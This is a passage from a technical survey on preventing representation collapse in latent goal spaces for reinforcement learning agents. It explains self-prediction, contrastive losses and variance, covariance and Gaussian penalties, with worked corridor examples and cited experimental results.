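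The result for G alone is the most informative about latent goals. Its Q-function treats the reward as a fixed number, so no gradient flows from the reward into the encoder, yet the embeddings still partly collapsed. A feedback loop could explain this. The Q-function's loss trains the encoder, the target encoder slowly copies it, and the target encoder computes the next rewards. If embeddings become more alike, the rewards shrink and the Q-function has fewer differences to predict, so the loss does less to make the encoder keep states apart. In ordinary value learning, variation in the reward protects against collapse, but here that variation disappears along with the differences between embeddings, and Q = 0 becomes an exact solution. The ablation doesn't test this explanation.

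### Why detached goals and slow targets only delay collapse

A common precaution is to detach the goal embedding by putting a stop-gradient on φ(g), so that only φ(s) receives the gradient of D. With φ(x) = w·x, for an agent at x with its goal at g, the derivative with respect to w becomes 2w(x − g)x, which depends on the agent's position as well as its offset from the goal. With a learning rate of 0.01, an agent at 1 with its goal at 2 multiplies w by 1.02, and an agent at 2 with its goal at 1 multiplies it by 0.96. If both pairs occur equally often, the average factor is 0.99, compared with 0.98 without the stop-gradient. Detaching the goal therefore halves the rate of shrinking but doesn't stop it. At that rate, w falls to 0.37 of its starting value after 100 steps.

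In self-prediction, a stop-gradient can keep the embeddings from collapsing, but only with a well-fitted predictor, and the goal distance has no predictor. To completely prevent the reward from drawing the embeddings together, one has to detach both φ(s) and φ(g), so that no gradient passes from the reward to the encoder.

When a slow target encoder computes the reward, an encoder update changes the reward only gradually. SGI's target encoder moves 1% of the way toward the encoder at each update, so it takes about 69 updates to absorb half of a change. This gives the Q-function a steadier reward to learn from. But the target encoder eventually catches up with the encoder, and G and S + G both showed signs of collapse despite using one. A target encoder that never changes would stop the drift, but the goal space would never improve.

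### Learning how much each goal dimension counts

Training can also weaken a goal one dimension at a time. *Variational Empowerment as Representation Learning for Goal-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Choi, Sharma et al., 2021) studies agents that alternate between learning a goal metric and learning a policy. Each agent first fits a probability distribution q(z|s) to recorded pairs of goals z and states s, to predict which goal it was pursuing from the state it reached. Ordinary reinforcement learning then trains the policy with log q(z|s) as its reward, leaving out a term that doesn't depend on the state. No gradient passes from the policy's update into the metric, but both updates increase the same quantity.

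In the adaptive-variance version, q is a Gaussian centred on the state itself, and training learns only its standard deviation σᵢ, or spread, in each dimension. The reward is

log q(z|s) = constant − Σᵢ log σᵢ − Σᵢ (zᵢ − sᵢ)² / (2σᵢ²).

A large σᵢ reduces the penalty for missing the goal in dimension i. Choi and colleagues tested this with a simulated point that moves in two dimensions. At every step, a random force of up to 40 units in either direction pushes the point along the second dimension, while the first is calm. The learned values of σᵢ were 0.368 for the calm dimension and 1.648 for the other, so the squared form above penalizes an equal miss 20 times as much in the calm dimension. In a ten-dimensional version, the agent reached its goals in the calm dimension faster than an agent with fixed σᵢ.

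Here the weighting is sensible, because the agent has almost no control over the windy dimension. But σᵢ only measures how far the agent misses, so it can be large either because the agent can't control a dimension or because it hasn't yet learned to. A robot that has never moved the cube would learn a large spread for the cube's position. The reward for moving the cube would then be small, which could delay the robot in discovering that it can move it.

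The term −log σᵢ, which comes from normalising the Gaussian, stops the spreads from growing without limit. Let m be the average squared miss in one dimension. The average reward from that dimension is −log σ − m/(2σ²), which is highest at σ² = m. If m = 4, the best spread is 2 and the reward is −1.19. With σ = 10, the distance term shrinks to −0.02, which on its own would look like near-perfect success, but the normalising term lowers the total to −2.32.

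However, the normalising term doesn't restore the weight of a neglected dimension. At the best spread, the distance part averages −½ whether the agent misses by 0.1 or by 10, so a plot of this part alone looks the same for a skilled agent and an unskilled one. The difference appears in log σ, which the policy can't change while it trains because the spreads are fixed then.

The term also fails to prevent collapse when the encoder embeds both states and goals. Halving all embeddings and all spreads leaves the distance part unchanged and raises −log σ by 0.69 in every dimension. Each further halving adds the same amount, so the likelihood increases as the embeddings collapse. The methods of Choi and colleagues avoid this. The adaptive-variance agent compares raw coordinates, and the versions with a neural encoder draw their goals from a fixed uniform distribution, which a constant encoder can't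 match. They also limit the spreads to between 0.3 and 10.

A small latent distance can correspond to a large real one. Choi and colleagues gave simulated running robots target states to match, and measured both the latent error and the error in velocity. Two versions with five-dimensional goals had almost equal squared latent errors, 0.019 and 0.017, but the second had more than twice the squared velocity error (1.352, compared with 0.604).

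A flexible metric can also become jagged instead of flat. Early in training the policy is nearly random, and a neural network can fit the random outcomes with a reward that changes sharply between neighbouring states. Choi and colleagues smoothed the metric with spectral normalisation, which limits how fast a network's output can change with its input. On a point-moving task with 20 discrete goals, the share of goals that the metric identified correctly rose from 0.91 to 0.96, but with 50 goals it fell from 0.83 to 0.78. Spectral normalisation doesn't prevent collapse, because it limits only how large the differences between embeddings can become, and a constant encoder satisfies any such limit.

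### Subgoal spaces that change during training

Hierarchical agents split a long task between two policies. A high-level policy picks a subgoal every few dozen steps, and a low-level policy earns a latent-distance reward for reaching it. Researchers have used hand-built subgoal spaces, spaces trained end to end with the policies and no objective of their own, and spaces trained with a separate loss, according to *Probabilistic Subgoal Representations for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024). A separate loss keeps the low-level reward from training φ directly, but the space still changes while both policies are learning to use it. The same subgoal vector can then stand for different places at different times, which changes the low-level policy's reward and the effect of each high-level choice.

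*Active Hierarchical Exploration with Stable Subgoal Representation Learning* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reports such a change when a four-legged robot learned to cross a U-shaped maze from images. After 250,000 steps, the high-level policy had to choose a subgoal above the robot's current embedding to send it the correct way from its starting position. By 650,000 steps, it had to choose one to the right of the embedding. The visit counts that the agent used to find unexplored areas also became unreliable, because they mixed visits recorded in the old and new embedding spaces.

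Li and colleagues train the encoder with a loss that pulls the embeddings of consecutive states together and pushes the embeddings of states 50 steps apart away from each other. To keep the space stable, they add the penalty ‖φ(s) − φ_old(s)‖, where φ_old is the encoder before the current update. They apply it only to the 30% of stored examples with the lowest loss, so the embeddings of newly explored areas can still change. With this penalty, embeddings near the start of the maze hardly changed after 250,000 steps. In ablations, the penalty and a sampling scheme that favours examples with high loss helped more on tasks with images than on tasks where the robot received its state as numbers.

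Stability can also preserve a bad embedding. The rule always selects the 30% of examples with the lowest loss, even when the loss is high for all of them. In a fully collapsed space, all examples have the same loss, and the penalty would hold 30% of them at the collapsed point, opposing the main loss. A stable space can also have misleading distances. In the U-shaped maze, the start and the goal stayed fairly close in the latent space although the path between them is long, because the loss sets no explicit distance for states more than 50 steps apart.

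Wang and colleagues aim for stability by using a Gaussian process, a statistical model that here assumes similar states should have similar subgoal embeddings. The model applies information from explored states to new ones, and they update the mapping as the agent sees more of the environment. The smoothness assumption alone wouldn't prevent collapse, because a constant mapping would satisfy it, but their loss also pushes the embeddings of distant steps apart.

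### Choosing which loss trains a shared encoder

Many agents have two networks that could train the encoder, an actor (the policy) and a critic, which estimates values, often as a Q-function. In some algorithms, the actor learns to choose actions that raise the critic's estimate. If both networks take the same embedding as input, the actor's gradient can raise that estimate either by improving the action or by changing the embedding the critic receives. This is the same as the goal-distance problem, with the critic's estimate in place of the reward.

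Yarats, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Sample Efficiency in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning from Images*, found that blocking the actor's gradient before it reached the shared image layers improved results considerably on simulated control tasks. Their agent, SAC+AE, trains these layers only on the critic's loss and on reconstructing the image. They argue that blocking the gradient loses no information about the task, because the actor's objective is derived entirely from the Q-function. It did slow the flow of information to the encoder, so they used a faster update rate for the target Q-function's encoder than for its other layers. *Image Augmentation Is All You Need* (2020) also blocks the actor's gradient, and *PAMD* (2026) still builds on this kind of architecture, training its encoder on the critic's loss and a representation loss.

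Other agents block the critic's gradient from the encoder instead. *A New Perspective on Transformers in Online Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control* (2025) reports that a transformer shared by the actor and critic failed when both trained it. When only the actor trained it, learning was stable and worked about as well as with two separate transformers. *Memory-State Critic for Asymmetric Actor-Critic with Application to Vision-Based Pursuit-Evasion* (2026) also lets only the policy gradient train the shared encoder, on the grounds that the critic's loss can destabilise algorithms that learn only from the current policy's data. Together with the earlier results, these favour letting only one of the two networks train a shared encoder, but the results differ on which one. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a dominant critic can leave features that suit value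 prediction but not the choice of actions, while a dominant actor can make the critic inaccurate.

The choice matters more for latent goals because the embedding also has to provide distances. Garcin and colleagues trained agents on 16 video games with either a shared encoder or separate ones, and measured how much information the embeddings carry for distinguishing consecutive moments from unrelated ones. The actor's own encoder had 96% less of this information than the shared encoder, and the critic's had 324% more. An encoder trained only by the actor is therefore a doubtful source of goal distances, even if the agent plays well. The critic's encoder does better on this measure, but a critic's loss offers little protection against collapse when the reward it predicts comes from the same encoder, as in SGI's goal-reaching loss.

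Giving the actor and critic separate encoders avoids the conflict between them. In Garcin and colleagues' experiments, an agent with two encoders outperformed one with a shared encoder and four times as many parameters. An agent with latent goals can also compute its reward with a third encoder that neither the actor nor the critic trains. They would still influence this encoder through the data if it keeps learning from the agent's observations. Garcin and colleagues found this kind of influence between the separate encoders of the actor and critic. The critic's estimates steered the policy towards observations that carried more information about value, and the actor's embeddings came to contain more of that information, although no gradient from the critic's loss reached them.

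## Contrastive learning with negative examples

Self-prediction has a collapsed solution because its loss only measures how well matching embeddings agree. Contrastive learning adds a comparison. Each state x_b in a batch comes with a match y_b, such as a later state from the same episode, and the matches of the other states serve as negatives. The most common version is the InfoNCE loss,

L = −(1/B) Σ_b log [exp f(x_b, y_b) / Σ_k exp f(x_b, y_k)],

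where B is the number of pairs in the batch and f is a similarity score, for instance the inner product of two embeddings or the negative distance between them. The fraction is the probability that the model gives to the true match among the B candidates.

A constant encoder gives all candidates the same score, so the fraction is 1/B and the loss is log B, the same as for a uniform guess. For a batch of 256, this is 5.55. An encoder that picks out the true match better than chance has a lower loss, so complete collapse is no longer the best solution.

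Suppose the corridor embedding φ(x) = c·x is trained on two pairs, a step from position 0 to 1 and a step from 9 to 10. The score is the negative latent distance, and each pair's end point is the other's negative. The loss is log 2, or 0.69, at c = 0 and falls to 0.55 at c = 0.04, to 0.37 at c = 0.1 and below 0.001 at c = 1. Gradient descent therefore stretches this embedding, whereas self-prediction with occasional slips shrank it.

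### What counts as a match

The choice of positives determines what a small latent distance means. Image methods such as SimCLR use two altered versions of the same picture, and CURL, an agent for control from images, does the same with camera frames. This makes the embeddings insensitive to cropping and similar changes, but the loss does not relate their distances to the number of steps between states. Another option is to pair frames close in time. *Contrastive Difference Predictive Coding* (2023) includes a loss of this kind, which trains the model to pick the correct next state from N candidates.

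The third option, a state the agent reached later in the same episode, is the most useful for latent goals because it makes similarity depend on reachability. The negatives usually come from other episodes. *ViSA* (2026), for example, uses states from attempts at other goals.

The negatives must also include every goal that can occur as a positive, as *Arrive and Survive* (2026) states explicitly. If position 10 of the corridor appeared only as a positive, no term in the loss would push other states away from it, and its embedding could end up close to all of theirs.

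### When the similarity is the critic

*Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) removed the separate latent-distance reward. The method trains one encoder, φ(s, a), for state-action pairs and another, ψ(g), for goals. Their inner product, φ(s, a)ᵀψ(g), is the critic, and the policy learns to choose actions that make it large. A positive example pairs a state and action with a state reached a random number of steps later, about 100 on average.

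With enough data and a flexible enough network, the best critic is

f*(s, a, g) = log [p(g | s, a) / p(g)].

Here p(g | s, a) is the probability of finding the agent at g after such a random delay, and p(g) is how common g is among future states overall. Since p(g) is the same for every action, the action with the highest score is the most likely to lead to the goal. A collapsed critic would give all actions the same score, so the policy would have nothing to learn from, but no reward would indicate success.

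The scores are less suitable for deciding whether the agent has reached its goal. Suppose goal A has a probability of 0.5 from the current state and makes up 25% of all future states, while goal B has a probability of 0.1 and makes up 1%. Dividing each probability by the goal's share gives 2 for A and 10 for B, so B gets the higher score although the agent is only one-fifth as likely to reach it. A single success threshold would therefore correspond to different probabilities for different goals.

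Morisse (2024), in *Analyzing and Simplifying Contrastive Reinforcement Learning*, also found that state-action embeddings and goal embeddings occupy separate regions of the latent space, so the distance between the two embeddings doesn't have to be near zero when the agent is at its goal. Replacing the two encoders with one did not lead to successful learning in Morisse's experiments.

Eysenbach and colleagues mainly used a binary loss, in which the critic classifies each pair as a match or not. Their InfoNCE version needs an extra penalty, because adding the same amount to all scores of one state-action pair leaves the loss unchanged. Suppose stepping left scores 1 for the goal and 0 for another candidate, while stepping right scores 3 for both. Only stepping left scores the goal above the other candidate, but the policy compares the two actions' scores for the goal, 1 and 3, and steps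 right. The penalty is the square of log Σ_k exp f(s, a, g_k), with a weight of 0.01, and it keeps the scores of different actions on a common scale.

In the hardest robot task that Eysenbach and colleagues tested, the arm had to move a block from one bin to another. Their method, working from images, succeeded in fewer than half of the attempts, but none of the rival methods made any progress. The environment counted an attempt as successful if the block was within 5 cm of its target, so a faulty embedding could not have inflated these results.

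### A goal that starts out close to everything

Contrastive agents usually practise on goals of varying difficulty. In *A Single Goal Is All You Need*, Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2025) gave their agent only the final, hard goal when collecting data. They expected this to fail because the critic's scores are meaningless for a goal the agent has never reached. When the task was to put a lid on a box, the single-goal agent first succeeded after 3,197 episodes, while a random policy had no success in 600,000.

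In *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025) explain this with an implicit reward, ψ(s)ᵀψ(g), which measures how similar a state's embedding is to the goal's. They prove that the policy maximises the discounted sum of this reward if each state-action embedding equals the average embedding of the states that follow it.

Before training, all embeddings are nearly the same, so the implicit reward is high everywhere. This is close to complete collapse, but the contrastive loss undoes it in the places the agent visits. A component that all embeddings share adds about the same amount to every score, so it doesn't help identify the true match. Because Bastankhah and colleagues fix the length of each embedding at 1, a shared component also leaves less room for differences between states, and training removes it.

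Their theorem covers an agent that explores a region without the goal, while the goal's embedding stays fixed. If the region's embeddings start as a shared multiple of ψ(g) plus independent random noise, training with a large batch and a small learning rate makes them perpendicular to ψ(g) with high probability. The implicit reward in that region falls to zero, and the policy moves to places where the reward is still high. Once the agent finds the goal, the goal becomes a positive example for the states leading to it, and their similarity to it rises.

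Bastankhah and colleagues tested this with a small model that stores one vector per state, without a neural network. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the states the agent visited most became the least similar to the goal before the first successes and the most similar afterwards. When they replaced the vectors with a table of scores for each pair of states, the agent needed about 100 times as many samples. They conclude that the exploration comes from compact embeddings trained contrastively, not from neural networks as such.

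In a further experiment on local collapse, the researchers fixed the embeddings of a patch in one room of a maze to equal the goal embedding. The agent visited that room far more often, and it frequently detoured through the patch even on runs that reached the real goal. Normally the loss would have lowered the patch's similarity to the goal after a few visits, but these embeddings were fixed. The correction also depends on where the agent goes. When the agent collected data by pursuing goals drawn uniformly from the maze, the embeddings of frequently visited states did not move far from the goal embedding.

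### A reward that ignores the decoys

DISCERN, an earlier method by Warde-Farley, Van de Wiele and colleagues (2018), in *Unsupervised Control through Non-Parametric Discriminative Rewards*, trains an embedding e and a policy together. The agent gets a goal image g from its own past observations and acts for a fixed number of steps. The embedding then has to identify g from the final state s_T among K decoys, which are other past observations. Training raises

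log q = log [exp(β·cos(e(s_T), e(g))) / Σ exp(β·cos(e(s_T), e(h)))],

where the sum runs over the goal and all decoys h, and β is K + 1.

Warde-Farley and colleagues found that max(0, cos(e(s_T), e(g))) worked better as the policy's reward than the obvious choice, log q, because it lies between 0 and 1 and doesn't vary with the random choice of decoys. But unlike log q, this reward can't reveal a collapsed embedding. If the embedding collapsed to one nonzero vector, every cosine would be 1 and the agent would receive the full reward after every episode. With nine decoys, log q would be −2.30, the score for guessing one in ten. The decoys protect DISCERN only through the training of the embedding, so log q is the number to monitor.

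In the Atari games Seaquest and Montezuma's Revenge, DISCERN learned to reach a large fraction of its goals, while agents rewarded by pixel distance, an autoencoder or an adversarial network did not reach them reliably. A hand-written detector measured success from the position of the player's character. In Seaquest, the agent matched the submarine's position and ignored the fish, which it can't control.

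The embedding can also leave out important information. On cartpole, where a moving cart has to balance a pole, DISCERN learned to match the cart's position but not the pole's angle. Warde-Farley and colleagues point out that most of the goal states are unstable, so the angle is hard to match. The objective may also contribute, because encoding the angle helps little if the cart's position already distinguishes the goal from the decoys.

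### Setting the scale of a subgoal space

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Balancing Exploration and Exploitation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Latent Landmark Graphs*, use a negative from the same episode. Their method, HILL, is a hierarchical agent that picks a subgoal every 50 steps. Like the encoder of Li and colleagues, HILL's learns by pulling consecutive states together and pushing apart states that are 50 steps apart. With HILL's settings, the loss is

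‖φ(s_t) − φ(s_{t+1})‖² + 0.1 / (‖φ(s_t) − φ(s_{t+50})‖ + ε),

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Under complete collapse the first term is 0 but the second is 0.1/ε, which is very large.

This loss also fixes the scale of the embedding. In a long corridor where the agent advances one position per step, φ(x) = c·x gives a loss of c² + 0.1/(50c), ignoring ε. The minimum is at c = 0.1, so consecutive positions end up 0.1 apart. A success threshold chosen for that scale would stay valid.

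Both states in each comparison come from the same episode, so a background that stays constant throughout the episode can't help to separate them. But if a robot gets stuck or walks in a circle, it may be in nearly the same place after 50 steps, and the loss then exaggerates whatever small difference remains.

HILL learned faster and reached higher success rates than four earlier methods on six simulated locomotion tasks. Parts of the method other than the contrastive loss, such as the graph it uses to choose subgoals, contributed to this lead, but adding only the contrastive loss to a basic hierarchical agent also improved learning.

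### Distances with a direction

Sense, which Hu introduced in November 2026, trains the encoder of a world model with InfoNCE as its only loss. The score is the negative of a directed distance,

d(x → y) = Σ_i max(0, y_i − x_i),

which counts only the coordinates that increase on the way from embedding x to embedding y. From (0, 0) to (3, −1) the distance is 3, and on the way back it is 1. The positives are states from later in the same episode. Pushing a cup over is possible but setting it upright again is not, so "tipped" occurs after "upright" in the data and never before it. Training makes the distance from upright to tipped short and the return distance long.

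Hu proves that a constant encoder is not a local minimum of this loss if some encoder has a positive margin, meaning that on average the state actually reached is closer than the average candidate. Take such an encoder f with margin m, and add a small multiple t of its output to the constant one. All distances are then t times those of f, and expanding the loss for small t gives

L = log B − t·m + O(t²).

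The loss falls as soon as t rises above zero. In the corridor example, the two true matches are each 1 unit away, while the candidates are on average 5.5 units away in one case and 4.5 in the other. So m is 4, and the loss initially falls at a rate of 4 per unit of c. The same argument works for an ordinary distance, but not for the inner products used in contrastive reinforcement learning, which don't scale in this way.

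The result describes the shape of the loss and doesn't cover the path training takes. An exactly constant encoder would receive no gradient in the usual implementation, but a randomly initialised network isn't constant, and none of Hu's runs collapsed. The predictor can't cause collapse because Hu trains it after the encoder, on fixed embeddings.

Hu compared Sense against an EMA target, VICReg and LeWorldModel, using the same network designs and data. The last two methods penalise badly spread embeddings, and they kept effective ranks of 25 to 32 in a 32-dimensional space, while Sense had effective ranks of 6 to 18. The EMA encoder came close to collapse on one task, with an effective rank of 1.6.

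More directions did not lead to better plans. The table shows how often planning failed for the farthest goals, which were 40 steps away in Cup and Cliff and 15 steps away in Pendulum. The last two columns show how many trials ended in an irreversible event when Hu trained with the same loss, using either a symmetric distance or the directed one.

| Task | Failures, three baselines | Failures, Sense | Irreversible events, symmetric distance | Irreversible events, Sense |
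|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | 38–52% | 0% | 33% | 0% |
| Cliff | 41–76% | 1% | 7% | 0% |
| Sokoban | 29–68% | 4% | 1% | 0% |
| Pendulum | 49–65% | 33% | 20% | 22% |

Better prediction would not have helped the baselines much. When Hu replaced the learned predictor with the true physics, LeWorldModel still failed in 54% of Cup trials and VICReg in 46%. The problem was therefore the distances. Far from the goal, the action that most reduced the Euclidean distance often led through an irreversible event.

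The symmetric version did not collapse, so the contrastive loss and its choice of positives are what prevent collapse. The direction adds information about what can be undone, which helped most in Cup and not at all in Pendulum. All four tasks use 32 × 32 images and data from a random policy, with three training runs per method, so they provide little evidence of how Sense would perform on real camera images.

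### When negatives are too easy, false or few

A positive margin is a weak requirement, because any feature that helps pick out the true match provides one, whether or not the agent can influence it. In *Contrastive Representations for Temporal Reasoning*, Ziarko, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) found that an encoder could match states almost perfectly from the walls alone in the puzzle game Sokoban, where each episode had a different maze. Hu's four tasks have no background that changes between episodes, so they don't test this weakness.

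Eysenbach and colleagues report a related failure after training. Their agent pushed an object to its goal in 78% of trials, and in 73% after the object changed colour. When the table changed from white to yellow, success fell to 0%.

Harder negatives are one remedy. *Learning Counterfactual World Models for Embodied Reasoning under Partial Observability* (2026) compares different actions taken from the same situation, and attempts that look alike but end differently. An encoder can't separate these by appearance alone. But the method needs the outcome of each attempt, which comes from the simulator's hidden state or from substitutes such as object trackers.

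False negatives push apart states that should be close. *MInCo* (2025) gives the example of a simulated running robot that stays in the same position for several steps early in training. Some negatives then can't be distinguished from positives, which adds noise to the gradient. *MInCo* replaces negatives with SimSiam's stop-gradient and predictor, which brings back the weaknesses of self-prediction.

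False negatives also make the loss harder to interpret. On average, InfoNCE can't fall below log B minus the mutual information between a state and its match, where B is the batch size. With eleven corridor positions, this information is at most log 11, or 2.40, so with a batch of 256 even a perfect encoder has an average loss of at least 3.15. It is therefore more useful to compare the loss with log B than with zero.

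Batch size affects how many hard negatives the encoder is trained on. If one state in a hundred is easy to confuse with the true match, a batch of 16 includes at least one such negative 14% of the time, and a batch of 256 does so 92% of the time. A larger batch also contains more false negatives. Eysenbach and colleagues used 256 pairs for agents that collect their own data and 1,024 for learning from fixed datasets, but they changed the network sizes at the same time, so their results don't isolate the effect of the larger batch.

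## Variance, covariance and Gaussian penalties

Contrastive learning keeps embeddings apart by comparing each one with negatives. Another approach penalises the encoder when the embeddings in a batch vary too little or along too few directions. It needs no negatives, so it avoids false negatives. Because the penalty discourages collapse, self-prediction can pass gradients through both the prediction and the target, without a stop-gradient.

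### A minimum spread for each coordinate

Bardes, Ponce and LeCun (2021), in *VICReg*, developed the best-known penalties of this kind for image embeddings. The variance penalty is

L_var = (1/d) Σ_j max(0, γ − √(Var(z_j) + ε)),

where z_j is coordinate j across the batch, d is the number of coordinates, γ is the target standard deviation (1 in their experiments) and ε is 0.0001. A coordinate with a standard deviation of 0.2 adds 0.8 to the sum and a constant one adds 0.99. A coordinate at or above the target adds nothing.

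In the corridor with occasional slips, the embedding φ(x) = c·x has a standard deviation of 3.16c, and the best prediction has an error of 0.09c². If the prediction error and the penalty have equal weight, the total loss falls until c = 0.316, where the standard deviation reaches 1 and the penalty becomes zero, and then rises slowly. Training therefore settles at c = 0.316 instead of 0. With a success threshold of 0.5, only positions 9 and 10 then count as the goal.

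Bardes and colleagues stress that the penalty must use the standard deviation, not the variance. At c = 0.01 in the corridor, the standard-deviation version pushes c outward with a slope of 3.0. With the same hinge on the variance, the slope would be only 0.2 and would keep shrinking as c did. An exactly constant encoder gets no gradient from either version.

### Copies and curves

The variance penalty treats each coordinate separately, so an encoder can satisfy it by repeating one useful number 50 times. That is dimensional collapse. The covariance penalty rules it out:

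L_cov = (1/d) Σ_{i≠j} C_ij²,

where C is the covariance matrix of the batch. Two identical coordinates with variance 1 have a covariance of 1, so L_var is 0 but L_cov is (1 + 1)/2 = 1. The covariance penalty can't replace the variance penalty, because a constant encoder has no covariance at all. When both are zero, C is diagonal with entries of about 1 or more, so every direction has a substantial variance.

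Bardes and colleagues tested the penalties on ImageNet by training a linear classifier on the finished encoder's output. With neither penalty, the encoder collapsed. Accuracy was 57.5% with the variance penalty alone and 68.6% with both. Adding the variance penalty to BYOL raised its accuracy from 69.3% to 70.2%. Bardes and colleagues suggest that stop-gradient methods may be collapsing very slowly, which the penalty would counteract.

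In these experiments, the penalties acted on the output of an extra network that Bardes and colleagues discarded after training. An agent with latent goals should apply them to the vectors used to compute its goal distance, since a well-spread output from a later network doesn't guarantee the same spread in an earlier network's output.

Coordinates can be uncorrelated and still depend on each other. Suppose the corridor encoder outputs two coordinates. Position is the only thing to encode, so a second coordinate proportional to x would be a copy. The encoder can avoid the covariance penalty by bending the corridor into a curve, with (x − 5)/3.16 as one coordinate and ((x − 5)² − 10)/8.83 as the other. Both have a standard deviation of 1, and their covariance is zero because the curve is symmetric about the middle. These are the latent distances to the goal at position 10:

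| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent distance to goal | 3.16 | 3.02 | 3.11 | 3.31 | 3.00 | 1.92 | 1.07 | 0 |

An agent that starts at 0 and moves only when the distance falls will stop at position 1. A planner would have to look at least five steps ahead to find a smaller distance. The representation has not collapsed, and both penalties are zero. The curve appears because the latent space has more coordinates than the environment has things to encode, and the penalties require every coordinate to vary.

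### PLDM: planning without rewards

Sobal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data*, used VICReg-style penalties in PLDM (Planning with a Latent Dynamics Model), which learns from recorded observations and actions without rewards. PLDM learns by self-prediction: it embeds the first observation, then predicts all later embeddings from that embedding and the actions. Maes and colleagues write out the full loss, in which the variance and covariance penalties compare different episodes at the same time step. Other terms concern changes over time and inverse dynamics.

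PLDM's planning cost sums the latent distance to the goal over every predicted step, and the planner replans after every action. Switching to a new task only requires changing the cost. For example, Sobal and colleagues reversed its sign to make the agent avoid a state.

PLDM was compared with five other methods on 23 datasets from two navigation environments. In Two-Rooms, a dot has to pass through a door and stop within 1.4 pixels of its goal in a 64 × 64 image. The environment measures this distance independently of the encoder. With 3 million steps of good data, PLDM succeeded in 79.6% of trials, the lowest rate of the six methods. Contrastive reinforcement learning succeeded in 89.3%.

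PLDM was more robust to poor data. When no recorded trajectory passed through the door, its success rate fell to 34.4%, compared with 14.7% for contrastive reinforcement learning. With only a few thousand recorded steps, PLDM still succeeded in almost half the trials. It was also the best at reaching goals in mazes with layouts absent from its training data, where the other methods did poorly.

These experiments compare whole methods, so they don't show how much the variance and covariance penalties contributed. PLDM's advantage in new mazes may come mostly from planning. The comparison with HILP is more informative about latent distance. HILP trains its embedding so that the distance between two states matches the number of steps between them, while PLDM's penalties spread the embeddings out without tying distance to travel time. HILP succeeded in every Two-Rooms trial, whether or not the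 training data included trips through the door.

### SIGReg: comparing the embeddings with a Gaussian

Balestriero and LeCun (2025), in *LeJEPA*, replace the two penalties with one. SIGReg (Sketched Isotropic Gaussian Regularization) pushes the embeddings towards a standard Gaussian cloud, which has variance 1 in every direction and independent coordinates. Testing for such a cloud directly is expensive in high dimensions, so SIGReg tests one direction at a time:

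1. Draw M random directions, each a vector u of length 1.
2. Project every embedding onto each direction. The projection h_n = u·z_n is a single number.
3. For each direction, use the Epps–Pulley test to measure how much the numbers h₁ to h_N differ from a standard Gaussian.
4. Average the results over the directions and add this average to the loss.

The Epps–Pulley test compares characteristic functions, which describe a distribution by its average cosine and sine at every frequency t. For the projected embeddings and the Gaussian these are

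φ_N(t) = (1/N) Σ_n exp(i·t·h_n) and φ₀(t) = exp(−t²/2).

The test statistic is T = ∫ w(t)·|φ_N(t) − φ₀(t)|² dt, where the weight w(t) reduces the influence of high frequencies. If all embeddings are at the origin, every h_n is 0 and φ_N(t) is 1 at every frequency. The Gaussian's value, φ₀(t), is 0.61 at t = 1 and 0.14 at t = 2, so T is well above zero.

Checking one direction at a time is enough because of the Cramér–Wold theorem. If the projections of a distribution match those of a Gaussian in every direction, the distribution is that Gaussian. The characteristic function of the embedding z at the frequency vector t·u is the average of exp(i·t·u·z), which is also the characteristic function of the projection onto u at frequency t. The projections in all directions therefore determine the full characteristic function, which uniquely determines the distribution.

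Balestriero and LeCun use an X-shaped cloud to show how SIGReg differs from covariance penalties. Such a cloud can be made by drawing a Gaussian number a and outputting either (a, a) or (a, −a) with equal probability. Each coordinate is a standard Gaussian and the covariance is zero, so VICReg's penalties do not detect the X shape. But when the points are projected onto one arm of the X, half of the projections are exactly zero, which the Epps–Pulley test detects. Balestriero and LeCun hid an X in two coordinates of a 1,024-dimensional Gaussian cloud with 100 points. Gradient descent on SIGReg removed it, using only ten random directions per step.

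### What the guarantee covers

The theorem requires every direction and the full distribution, but training uses a limited number of directions and a batch of data. Balestriero and LeCun also bound the average mismatch that can remain when a fixed set of M directions matches perfectly. The bound shrinks in proportion to M^(−2α/(d−1)), where d is the number of coordinates and α measures how smooth the distribution of embeddings is. With 192 coordinates and 1,024 directions, this factor is 0.93 for α = 1 and about 0.001 for α = 95.5, so the bound is useful only for very smooth distributions. Balestriero and LeCun report that, in practice, drawing 16 new directions at every step can outperform using thousands of fixed ones.

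The guarantee describes embeddings for which the penalty is zero, but doesn't ensure that training reaches them. For a one-dimensional Gaussian embedding with standard deviation s, and the weight w(t) = exp(−t²/2), the slope of T with respect to s is −0.31 at s = 0.1 and −0.03 at s = 0.01. (LeJEPA also multiplies T by the number of samples.) The push away from collapse therefore fades as the embedding shrinks. *VISReg* (Wu, Balestriero and Levine, 2026) found the same weakness in simulations of different stages of collapse. Training may still avoid collapse, because the pull of the prediction error fades at the same rate. In the corridor, its slope is 0.18c. Which of the two is stronger near collapse depends on their weights in the loss.

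VISReg corrects the weakness by controlling scale and shape separately. The scale penalty for each coordinate is (1 − σ)², where σ is the coordinate's standard deviation, so the penalty's slope approaches −2 rather than 0 near collapse. To control shape, VISReg rescales every coordinate to a standard deviation of 1, projects the embeddings onto random directions, sorts the projections and compares them with the values expected from a Gaussian. Wu and colleagues report that VISReg was more accurate and trained more stably than SIGReg and VICReg on image datasets with little variety or many rare classes. They did not test control tasks.

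Balestriero and LeCun also prove that a Gaussian distribution of embeddings is the best choice for several kinds of prediction when the task is not known in advance. Measuring the distance to a goal is a different use of embeddings. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) gives conditions under which the embedding equals the true state of the world up to a rotation or reflection. Rotations and reflections preserve distances, so under those conditions the latent distance to a goal would equal the distance between the true current state and the true goal state.

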